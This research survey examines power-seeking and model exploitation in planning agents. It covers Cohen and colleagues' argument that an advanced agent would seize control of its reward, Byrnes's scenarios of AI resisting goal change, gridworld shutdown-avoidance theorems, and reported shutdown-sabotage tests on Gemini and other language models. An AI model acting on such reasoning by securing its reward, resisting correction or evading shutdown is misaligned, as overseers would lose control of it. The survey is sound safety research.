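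The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports the view that an agent needs an accurate model to be competent at many goals. Richens and colleagues also consider agents that act consistently with their own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Their procedure recovers such an agent's subjective model from its choices, with bounded error. In principle, someone could use the recovered model to find options that the agent wrongly believes it has, before it tries to reach them.

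This argument for correction is limited because a planner that is certain a nonexistent option is real sees no point in testing it, and because an agent has to judge a proposed repair using the model it already has. In an example from the same forum post, designers train the model to predict, falsely, that forbidden actions such as deceiving people lead to a terminal state with a very negative reward. The agent has enough information to work out that this prediction is false. But it rejects the correction because it predicts that its corrected self would take forbidden actions, and its present model still predicts that these lead to that terminal state. If someone else corrected the model, the restraint would disappear while the goal and the search stayed the same, as the *disguise* hypothesis describes. The post presents this as a hypothetical case and does not recommend it as a safety method.

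### A good model with the wrong goal

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who uses neuroscience to think about future AI, thinks the main danger lies elsewhere. *My AGI Threat Model* describes a system with three learned parts: a world model, a value function that rates the things represented in the model, and a planner that uses both. Programmers write a separate reward calculation that trains the value function. All the learned parts keep changing after deployment, which Byrnes considers unavoidable because the system otherwise could not learn an idea in conversation and use it later.

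The system can therefore keep correcting its predictions against experience, but experience won't necessarily correct its values in the same way. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards. If programmers punish a system when they catch it lying, it may come to dislike lying, or only getting caught. It may also give credit to the wrong cause. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who felt butterflies on a date and thought she had found true love, then learned she was coming down with flu.

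Byrnes argues that most possible value functions would give a capable planner reason to avoid shutdown, protect its goals and gain power, because a value function rates things in the world model, and most of those things are lasting patterns that an agent could multiply or make more secure without limit. Byrnes suggests picking a random word from the dictionary to illustrate this. The argument resembles the permutation count, applied to the contents of a learned model. Thorstad's objection applies here too, because training does not select goals at random.

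Byrnes also describes a more plausible accident. A programmer who cares about climate change tries to build a system that does what the programmer wants. The system instead comes to value solving climate change for its own sake, so it has a reason to resist when the programmer tries to change its goal. The system doesn't need to be wrong about how the world works for this to happen, and a better world model would only make it more effective at resisting.

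A change in the world model can also alter what the system values. Byrnes imagines a system that is helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. As with disguise, observers would have been wrong to trust its earlier behaviour. But disguise requires the goal to stay the same while the model improves, whereas here a new and possibly false belief changes what the old goal applies to.

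Byrnes treats model exploitation as a weakness that a capable system would largely outgrow. This is plausible for errors the system meets often, but less so for rare or irreversible steps, where a single mistake may leave no chance to learn. Byrnes defends the post's design by pointing to existing model-based systems such as MuZero and to the human brain, but neither comparison shows how quickly an advanced planner would stop exploiting its model.

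### Two models of where reward comes from

Byrnes notes that a value function that assigns value to the reward signal itself always fits the reward history. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) develops this observation into an argument that an advanced agent would take control of its reward. The agent in the paper has to learn its goal from what it observes while it plans in an unknown environment.

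Suppose a supervisor inspects a room every evening and types a score between 0 and 1, which a cleaning robot receives as its reward. The robot has a state model, in which the reward depends on how clean the room is, and a signal model, in which the reward is whatever number comes from the keyboard. As long as the supervisor types honest scores, both models predict every reward equally well. Cohen and colleagues call this a fundamental ambiguity in the data about the goal.

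The models disagree about what will happen if the robot leaves the room dirty and types a 1 itself. The state model predicts a reward of 0 and the signal model predicts 1, so the robot can test them. Suppose honest cleaning earns 0.8 a day, the robot gives the signal model probability p, and N days remain after the test. On the day of the test, the robot expects p instead of 0.8. If the signal model is right, it can then earn an extra 0.2 on each remaining day. The test therefore raises its expected total reward if

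p > 0.8/(1 + 0.2N).

With 1,000 days left, the robot should run the test even if it gives the signal model a probability of only 0.4%. With ten days left, the threshold is 27%. A robot that maximizes only today's reward needs to be 80% confident, which helps explain why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as a possible remedy. They also discuss imitation learning, risk aversion and other approaches, and have concerns about each.

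The robot receives whatever number comes from the keyboard, so the test favours the signal model, and no later observation can refute it. Once the robot types a 1 every day, it cannot raise its daily reward, but it can make the reward last longer. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone takes the keyboard away for good, the robot can expect about 100 more days of reward. If it reduces that chance to 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000. The robot therefore gains from controlling its power supply, the building and anyone who might interfere. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

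This leads to real power because the robot's model of the physical world is accurate. If the robot wrongly believed that an unplugged keyboard would give it reward, it would learn of its mistake when it tried the keyboard and got none. The same kind of test confirms the signal model, because that model correctly predicts what the robot will receive, even though it misidentifies what the designers wanted.

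The argument depends on several assumptions. An advanced agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would, or it might never consider the signal model. It must also have some way to interfere with its reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that an AI restricted to a few simple actions may have no way to do so, while one with internet access could have many. The argument also assumes that an advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game, including a contest with people over control of the reward. Finally, the calculation shows that the agent must lose little enough by running the test and must not start out almost certain of the state model.

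*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) tries to control which model the agent adopts. Its agent, BoMAI, works in separate episodes in a closed room with a human operator. A model in which reward during an episode depends on the outside world may predict the rewards in the room as well as a model that tracks only the room, but it would give the agent a reason to seek power outside. The paper argues that an accurate model of the first kind needs more memory because it has to track both the room and the outside world, so a large enough penalty on memory should lead the agent to reject it. BoMAI would then see no benefit within the episode from changing anything outside the room.

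Another objection is that a trained agent might not want reward at all. Foster, again posting as cfoster0, compared such an agent to a monk who can work out that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding and still not want them. Michael Cohen replied that the assumption about hypotheses concerns what the agent will do, not just what it could do, and includes deliberately modelling where reward comes from. Cohen also argued that the agent's deeper motive does not matter. If a game-playing agent uses reward to refine its idea of success and then pursues success, it is in effect pursuing reward. Similarly, one can predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House without knowing why he wanted to.

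Foster answered that the monk does model the origin of the reward and still does not seek it. This seems right about agents whose training gave them another goal. Cohen's argument is stronger for a planner that keeps learning to predict reward and chooses whatever action it predicts will bring the most. Planners like those Tian and colleagues tested measure their distance from a fixed goal image and receive no reward signal during planning, so they have no such signal to test or secure.

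## Experiments in which planners exploit learned dynamics

Experiments on model exploitation usually measure only task performance, but some include the comparisons needed to test the three hypotheses. A few compare the same planner under wrong and accurate dynamics, and others give a planner many goals while keeping its wrong model fixed.

### Surviving in an imagined game

The agent that learned to put out imaginary fireballs trained inside a model fitted to 10,000 games of random play. The model, a recurrent neural network, predicted each next frame in compressed form and whether the agent would die. The agent chose its moves from the compressed frame and the network's hidden state, which holds the model's memory of the game so far. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) attribute the exploit partly to this access to the hidden state, which they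 compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The agent could therefore learn movements that steered the hidden state away from fireballs, whether or not those movements would work in the real game.

They reduced the problem by raising the model's temperature, a number that sets how randomly it samples the next frame. At higher temperatures, fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no apparent reason. The table gives average survival in time steps.

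| Temperature in training | Survival in the model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) remarks that the high scores in the model suggested the agent had learned to play Doom. Raising the temperature from 0.50 to 1.15 cut survival time in the model by more than half but increased it more than fivefold in the real game, past the 820 steps of the best entry on the public leaderboard. At 1.30, survival time fell in both. Results varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 steps in the real game at 1.15.

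Death removes every option, so survival time roughly measures how long the agent kept any real power. Policies trained at the lowest temperature survived less than a fifth as long as policies trained at 1.15. This resembles displacement, but neither model was accurate, and survival was itself the goal.

The same flaw might have produced imitation in agents with other goals. An agent that expects the monsters never to fire also expects to have plenty of time for anything else the game allows, which would help with most goals. Ha and Schmidhuber did not train agents with other goals in this game.

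### Balls that pass through cups

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) ran the same planner, based on the cross-entropy method, with learned dynamics and with the simulator's exact dynamics. They used five simulated systems: a pole on a cart, a finger that spins an object, a cup with a ball on a string, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. For each system, they trained neural networks on 500 recorded episodes, which ranged from random movements to expert ones. They tuned the planner on the simulator and kept its settings fixed, so differences in behaviour came from the model.

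On four of the five systems, planning with the networks earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. However, the planner often overestimated its reward with the networks, which rarely happened with the simulator. For the humanoid, it overestimated its reward at almost every time step, and its plans had the humanoid floating in mid-air.

The planner exploited the model most readily where two moving bodies touch. In the cup task, it often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The networks predicted this collision correctly when Lutter and colleagues gave them action sequences that did not come from the planner, but the planner's search found actions for which they predicted that the ball would go through. Motion changes abruptly at a contact, so a small error about where two bodies meet can lead to a completely different prediction.

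Averaging the predicted reward over an ensemble of five networks doubled the planner's reward in the cup task for one type of network and raised it by up to 20% on the other systems. Larger ensembles added little, and Lutter and colleagues conclude that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation. Lower prediction error also did not guarantee better planning. When they trained networks to predict further ahead, the error kept falling, but with very long horizons the planner's reward fell too in the finger and cup tasks.

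This experiment has the design needed to test for displacement, but Lutter and colleagues measured reward rather than options. The agent can get the ball into the cup by swinging it over the rim, so the error added an impossible route to a real option. The floating humanoid is closer to a nonexistent option, but its goal was to stand, and floating served that goal in particular. Lutter and colleagues also transferred their networks to different tasks, which varies the goal as a test for imitation requires, but they again compared performance rather than which states the planner tried to reach.

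### Longer searches that lose working plans

The test that showed success falling on the Wall task executes the plan after every round of the search. Tian and colleagues applied it to 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. If an earlier plan solves the problem but the final plan does not, the search has replaced a working plan with one that scores better under the model. They call the share of solved problems lost in this way the adversarial rate, by analogy with adversarial images, which are optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them.

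The experiments used three world models released by other researchers: DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM. Wall, TwoRoom and PointMaze are navigation tasks. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and in Reacher, a jointed arm reaches for a target. The experiments tested both the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which updates its plan by averaging candidate plans, with more weight on those that have better predicted outcomes.

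| Task | Planner and world model | Solved problems lost by the final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% (25 of 151) |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) |
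| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | none of 46 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | none of 50 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, four lost 6% to 8%, and two lost none. CEM with DINO-WM lost half its solutions on Wall but none on PushT or PointMaze. How much a planner exploits its model therefore depends heavily on the model's errors, not just on how long the planner searches.

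Tian and colleagues then looked for a score that would identify failing plans in advance. They measured how often each score ranked a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, where guessing gives 50%. The figure for predicted cost was 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other measures of unfamiliarity reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. Many failing plans on Wall used actions larger than any in the training data, but scores based on this reached only 63%. Limiting actions to the range of the training data reduced losses on Wall from 52% to 37%, but it lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom.

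Failing plans were hard to recognise because their predicted endings looked ordinary. On Wall, the predicted final states of all but one were as close to the training data as real frames are. The model predicted that the planned movements would reach the real place in the goal image, not a strange state that existed only in the model, but those movements would not actually lead there.

The Wall problems also varied the goal while the model's errors stayed the same. The predicted end states matched the individual goals instead of clustering in one region, which counts against imitation. But this evidence is weak, because a goal image shows a real place, so states that don't exist are unlikely to score best. The planner also looked only 25 actions ahead, so it gained nothing by keeping options open beyond that.

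### The mislabelled positions behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted that an action would change the agent's position half as much as it really does. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake.

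When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose from 39% to 82% and losses fell from 52% to 5%. Further training on the uncorrected data hardly helped. On a set of 50 problems, it gave a 42% success rate, compared with 84% for training on the corrected data.

Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to testing whether model errors disguise power-seeking, because the model was corrected while the goals and the search stayed the same. After the correction, the planner reached the goal, but it did not start avoiding shutdown or moving towards places with more options. An agent in the wrong room can still walk back through the door, so if it is patient, it has almost the same POWER in either room. The failures on Wall therefore reduced its real power very little.

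### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also found a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. If a plan's actions really lead from one predicted state to the next, those actions should be inferable from the two states. Failing plans often don't pass this test, because their actions don't match the movement the model predicts.

The tested models make one prediction per block of five actions, and different blocks can have the same result. An agent that moves right by 1 unit five times ends up in the same place as one that moves 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0 units. The check therefore recovers only the sum of the actions in each block, which is 5 in both cases. The check has three steps.

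1. Train a small network on recorded data to estimate this sum from the states before and after a block.
2. For each candidate plan, apply the network to the predicted states and compare its estimates with the planned sums. The mean squared difference over all blocks is the plan's residual, r.
3. Rank the candidates by ĉ + λr instead of by the predicted cost ĉ alone. The planner resets the weight λ in every round so that costs and residuals have comparable influence.

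Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.6 and a residual of 0.9, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a residual of 0.1. With λ = 1, their totals are 1.5 and 1.1, so the planner keeps the working plan. The residual can correct the planner's choice without reliably identifying failing plans, as long as it outweighs the model's error in comparing the candidates for one problem.

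With the check, CEM's success rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. The success of MPPI with JEPA-WM rose from 56% to 94% on Wall. A more traditional remedy, penalising disagreement among five predictors, reached only 61% on Wall with DINO-WM. The check did not significantly improve planners that already lost few solutions, and with JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67% to 52%.

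Executing sets of 50 candidates on Wall helped explain the improvement. In round 10 of the ordinary search, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so the search was selecting mostly on the model's errors. With the check, the figure was still 80% in round 20.

Stopping early and planning again also worked well on Wall. When each search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could make a second plan from where the first left it, the unmodified planner succeeded 88% of the time, against 89% with the check. This works only if a failed first plan leaves the agent somewhere it can recover from, so it would not help an agent that had shut itself down or entered a dead end.

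### Shorter searches and different candidates

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a case with little sign of exploitation. The planner starts from five action sequences proposed by a trained policy, improves each with a single gradient step, and plans again after every action. One version evaluates the world model 75 times per action, compared with 120,000 times for two earlier planners. On Acrobot Swingup, where an agent must swing up a two-link pendulum, predicted and obtained returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

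Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short prediction horizon and frequent replanning explain the small gap, and they note that models of other environments may be less accurate. In separate tests, extra gradient steps or a longer horizon sometimes worsened performance. A planner that stays close to a trained policy has little chance to find either its model's errors or unfamiliar options, so the absence of exploitation here does not imply a tendency to seek real power.

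*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined a planner that searches much longer. In its AntMaze task, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a place shown in an image. The planner has three levels, of which the upper two choose subgoals and the lowest chooses movements. Each level improves its plans with up to 90 gradient steps through a fixed world model.

At 720 points in the task, Liu and colleagues saved the simulator's state and executed plans from different stages of the search. The first 10 search steps reduced the executed error (the squared distance from the subgoal in latent space) from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The gap between predicted and executed error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

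The model was also no better than chance at picking the best plan from those the search produced. At each of 300 saved states, Liu and colleagues executed eight plans from the gradient search and eight from recorded behaviour. The model picked the best of the eight recorded plans 27% of the time, about twice the chance rate of 12.5%, but picked the best of the eight search plans only 12% of the time. The search had already optimised all eight of its plans for low predicted error, and the remaining differences did not indicate which would work.

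The CriticJEPA method trains a separate network to propose plans for the current goal and uses the world model mainly to choose among them. On AntMaze, the original planner succeeded 67.6% of the time. A single proposal without selection succeeded 44.7% of the time, and using the world model to choose from a pool of proposals raised this to 78.7%. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the proposal, raised it to 89.1% with about a twenty-sixth of the original planner's computation.

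In AntMaze, planners also chose nonexistent options by placing some subgoals inside walls. Liu and colleagues trained a simple decoder to convert the top level's subgoals into maze positions. Across 50 tasks, the original planner placed 2.31% of these subgoals inside walls, compared with 0.31% for CriticJEPA without gradient steps. On 24 tasks that the original planner solved in only some runs, 2.34% of the subgoals were inside walls in failed runs and 0.89% in successful ones.

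These subgoals would be evidence of imitation if the subgoals for many different goals clustered in the same stretch of wall, such as one that seemed to open onto a large part of the maze. Liu and colleagues report how often the decoded subgoals fell inside walls, but not whether they clustered. Their improvement does not test for disguise either, because they changed only the search, not the model.

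### Repairing the model with new data

Model exploitation partly corrects itself when a program keeps collecting data from the real environment. The planner steers toward states where the model overestimates reward, the program records the real outcomes, and refitting the model to them reduces the overestimate. The planner may then find another error, so one round of data is rarely enough.

In *COPlanner*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) speed this process up by penalizing uncertainty while the policy trains on imagined experience and rewarding it while the agent acts in the real environment. They train an ensemble of models and measure uncertainty, u, by the variance of the predictions. When choosing an action, their program adds α·u to the predicted reward at each step, where the weight α is negative in imagined experience and positive in the real environment.

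Suppose one action has a total predicted reward of 10 with a total uncertainty of 3, and another has a certain reward of 9. For tasks where the agent observes positions and velocities directly, Wang and colleagues set α to −2 in imagination and +1 in reality. The first action then scores 4 in imagination and 13 in reality, while the second scores 9 in both. The policy therefore trains on the second action, but the agent tries the first in the real environment and learns whether the predicted reward was accurate.

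This made the models more accurate and the agents more capable. On a simulated walking task, COPlanner reduced the number of real steps an existing method needed to reach a score of 700 from about 100,000 to about 60,000. In two tasks with image observations, prediction error was at first higher with COPlanner than without it, because the agent had collected more varied experience, but later became much lower. Exploration in the real environment improved performance more on its own than caution in imagined rollouts did. In one training run with sparse rewards, using caution without exploration kept the agent from learning a useful policy.

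The method relies on the models in the ensemble disagreeing where they are wrong. If they all learn the same mistake, as they might from the mislabelled Wall data, their disagreement may not reveal it. New data also help only if they are correct where the model is wrong. An agent can test a prediction about an irreversible step only if someone can restart the agent afterwards, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible elsewhere.

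### Repairing the model with judgements of realism

People can often see that an imagined event is impossible even when they can't demonstrate the right behaviour. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such judgements to correct a model's dynamics. A judge sees two transitions and chooses the more realistic one. The training method treats the model's probabilities for the two transitions as a prediction of that choice. If the model gives passing through a wall a probability of 0.6 and stopping at it 0.4, the predicted probability that the judge will prefer stopping is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4. When the judge does prefer stopping, training raises that probability.

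Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask the judge which path is more realistic rather than which is better at the task. In one illustration, an imagined path through a wall reaches the goal in three steps, while a possible path takes seven. A person asked which is better at the task may choose the shorter path and so reinforce the model's error.

The RENEW method chooses comparisons mostly from states where the models in an ensemble disagree. In 10×10 mazes, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the same number were spread evenly over states. All the judgements came from a program that compared each option with the true transition, so the results don't yet show how well human judgements would work. Each judgement also carries little information, so learning a model from scratch took about a million of them to reach roughly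 the accuracy that 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions gave.

A planner may still be able to exploit a model that is 97.2% accurate. With four possible moves from each of up to 100 cells, as many as 11 transitions would still be wrong, and one false gap in a wall is enough for a planner to plan a shortcut that doesn't exist. The main results concern prediction error and uncertainty, not how a planner behaved after the repair.

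Repairing a model can also damage predictions that were already correct. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, 100,000 evenly spread judgements increased the model's error from 0.0377 to 0.0428, while RENEW reduced it to 0.0257. In the maze, evenly spread judgements also caused the model to mispredict a few transitions it had previously predicted correctly. An experimenter testing for disguise would need to check for this damage.

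Tian and colleagues give another reason not to judge a repair by average accuracy. When they recalculated some of LeWM's internal statistics for TwoRoom, the model's error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the planner lost slightly more of its solutions (10% instead of 7%) and its success stayed about the same. Correcting the positions on Wall had a much larger effect because it removed the error that the planner was exploiting.

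A successful repair makes a planner better at whatever its goal requires. If real options help with that goal, the planner should also become better at getting and keeping them. This prediction follows from the theory, and none of these experiments tested it.

### Which tasks offered different amounts of real power

No study in this section measured POWER or counted the options an agent still had at the end. Some tasks did contain irreversible steps, where differences in real power can be large.

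| Task | Possible differences in real power | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | Death ends the game | Survival time, which was also the reward |
| Wall, TwoRoom, PointMaze, AntMaze | Small for a patient agent that can retrace its steps | Success, and subgoals inside walls in AntMaze |
| Cube, PushT, cup and ball | Possible if an object ends up out of reach | Success or reward |
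| Walker, humanoid | Possible if the agent falls and cannot get up | Reward |
| Sokoban | Large, because some pushes are permanent | Prediction error |

Sokoban would suit a direct test. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and every arrangement that needs it elsewhere becomes unreachable. An experimenter could assign random rewards to arrangements of the boxes, run the same planner before and after correcting the model's errors, and count the arrangements still reachable after each run. A model that wrongly allowed boxes to leave corners would make permanent pushes look reversible. If the planner pushed boxes into corners under most of the random rewards, and avoided doing so once the model was correct, the experiment would demonstrate both displacement and disguise.

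## Evidence of power-seeking in trained agents

The planners in those experiments pursued goals their designers gave them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets its goal, if it has one, from its rewards. Those rewards do not determine what it will pursue in situations that training did not cover.

### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the power-seeking theorems still apply when training shapes the goal. They assume the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function that makes the agent's actions optimal in the states it visited during training.

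In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so it could have learned either to seek the coin or to run to the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a state it never visited during training. One action shuts the agent down, and no action leads back to a state it visited in training. Rewards in these new states did not affect training, so swapping them turns one goal compatible with training into another. This lets Krakovna and Kramar use Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem.

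Suppose a goal gives a one-time reward of 5 for shutdown and 3 per step for a state that the agent can reach at step k and then stay in forever. The discounted number of visits to that state is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). If this number is above 1, swapping the two rewards makes the agent avoid shutdown, because it can now collect more than 5 by staying in that state and only 3 by shutting down. Every such state within 22 steps meets this condition when γ = 0.9, but only those one step away do when γ = 0.5. If n states meet it, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is 90% for nine states.

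The proof requires that shutdown give reward only once. If shutdown gave reward at every step, as in the eight-state example, an agent that discounts future reward might still prefer shutdown after the swap, because the other state takes longer to reach.

Krakovna and Kramar turn the count into a forecast by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax, and it is the one Thorstad challenges. Their own CoinRun example gives a reason to doubt it. A goal drawn uniformly would attach arbitrary rewards to the unfamiliar levels, but the agent kept doing something that had worked in training. An agent might carry over indifference to shutdown in the same way.

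A planner with a learned model faces a further difficulty because the model has no data on states that training never reached. The planner might therefore avoid a shutdown that exists only in the model and fail to avoid a real one.

### Measurements in small environments

Shutdown avoidance is a convenient measure of power-seeking. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent seeking power in almost any sense will avoid shutdown. They add that an agent that accepts shutdown could probably do only limited damage, because people would switch it off once they noticed the problem.

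POWER is harder to measure, but Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, mapped it in gridworlds, where an agent moves between the cells of a grid. Harris drew many random reward functions and computed the best policy for each. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. As the discount factor rose, making the agent more far-sighted, the cells with the most POWER narrowed to a few near the centre. But each map's colours are scaled to its own highest and lowest values, and for a far-sighted agent the actual differences between neighbouring cells are tiny, because it can undo its moves.

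These maps show where the options are, but they don't show whether a trained agent would go there. In reply to a reader, Harris suggested recording an agent's POWER at every state it visits. Harris expected POWER to rise as the agent moved to a central position and then fall as it committed to its goal, reaching zero if the agent pursued a single goal to the end. If so, an experimenter who counted options only at the end of a run could miss power-seeking.

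Other researchers have trained agents not to care about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes gridworld experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, in which an agent could lengthen its game by moving onto a button. They designed the reward to make the agent choose at random between a long game and a short one, and do its task well in either. They measured its neutrality by the entropy of the game's length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. In these small worlds, designers could train away the preference for staying on, which we would not expect if agents' goals were drawn uniformly at random.

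Another method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes how an agent could escape most of the penalty. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables the shutdown mechanism within two steps, and the only other goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. The agent could still disable the mechanism after waiting one step, so disabling it immediately changes the attainable value by only 1. Compared with actually shutting down, the change is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. The paper's remedy is to use a model to predict what would happen several steps later if the agent did nothing, but the large penalty disappears if the model fails to predict the shutdown.

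### Agents that seek empowerment

Some researchers reward agents directly for having options. They use empowerment, which in general is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state they lead to:

E(s) = max I(a; s′ | s), over all ways of choosing the actions a.

Here I is the mutual information between the action sequence a and the resulting state s′. If an agent can steer to any of six states with certainty, its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

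An agent that computes empowerment with a learned model should be especially prone to seeking power that exists only in the model. In the worked example with five nonexistent end states beyond the dead end d, the model gives an empowerment of 2.58 bits at d and 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) at the hub. The ordinary planner entered the dead end for two thirds of its goals, but an agent seeking empowerment would enter it every time, although its real empowerment there is zero.

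Maximizing empowerment can work when the agent has an accurate model of the dynamics. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), an agent that knew the equations of a pendulum learned to swing it upright, where the agent has the most influence over the pendulum's next movement. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) compared three ways of estimating empowerment. All three brought a ball to the middle of a box, where it can move in any direction, but only the paper's own method consistently kept a pendulum upright. Bad estimates may have kept the other agents away from the position with the most options, which would be a form of displacement. Those agents may instead have learned poor policies from good estimates.

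*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) comes closer to comparing modelled options with real ones. Its method converts images and actions into vectors, treats the final state as a noisy signal of the actions, and calculates how much information that signal can carry, a quantity called empowerment. The resulting empowerment map was "qualitatively similar" to the one computed from the original states. But an agent that maximises empowerment heads for the highest point on the map, so one false peak could mislead it even if the rest were right.

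*INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) adds an empowerment term to a world model learned from images, partly to help the model ignore irrelevant background video. On simulated robot tasks, the resulting agent earned higher returns from less experience than earlier methods. This suggests that at least some of the control it gained was real, but does not show how much of the empowerment estimated by the model was real.

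No experiment seems to have followed an agent that exploits errors in its learned world model and checked whether the options it gained in the model existed in the environment. This would be simple to check in a simulator by computing empowerment twice at each state the agent visits, once with the learned model and once with the simulator. If empowerment rose along the agent's path under the learned model but fell under the simulator, that would be direct evidence that the agent was seeking power that existed only in its model.

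### Shutdown tests on language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from language model agents that run commands and use software tools. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some of these models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version of this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that requesting the next one would shut Gemini down. The table shows how often it made that request anyway. The last row instead shows how often it complied with a shutdown after finishing the work. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

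| What Gemini's instructions said | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and Gemini must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but Gemini will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than an immediate request as non-compliance, including trying to submit answers early or looking at the files, so the first figure does not mean that Gemini resisted shutdown 93% of the time. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under the last three conditions.

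Google DeepMind's team concluded that Gemini was unsure which instruction took priority, and that the test gives little evidence of a wish to survive. Palisade had earlier tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. The team also found Palisade's instructions less effective than its own, and took this as further evidence that the results depend heavily on wording.

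A commenter on the post objected that Gemini avoided shutdown because shutdown would have stopped it from finishing its task, which is what instrumental convergence means. In the commenter's view, the clearer instructions showed only that Gemini gave more weight to instructions than to this reasoning. A second commenter distinguished a narrow version, in which a model protects one task it has been given, from a general one, in which training makes a model preserve itself whenever it can. The first commenter saw no real difference, arguing that a model that reasoned further would conclude that staying on helps with most tasks.

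The theorems predict that an agent will avoid shutdown when shutdown would prevent it from getting something it wants, as was the case here until the instructions changed. They do not predict a drive to survive for its own sake, and the results count against one, since Gemini accepted being wiped. Gemini had only one kind of task, so the test does not show whether many different goals would lead to the same behaviour.

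Gemini may also have misjudged its situation. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, it raised the possibility in its reasoning that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. It failed less often after a warning, but raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. If it acted on that idea, it avoided shutdown partly because of a wrong belief about its environment.

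In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how much doubts about the source of a shutdown request matter. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave each model a way to check whether a request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of those based on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% of those based on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those based on real developers' conversations.

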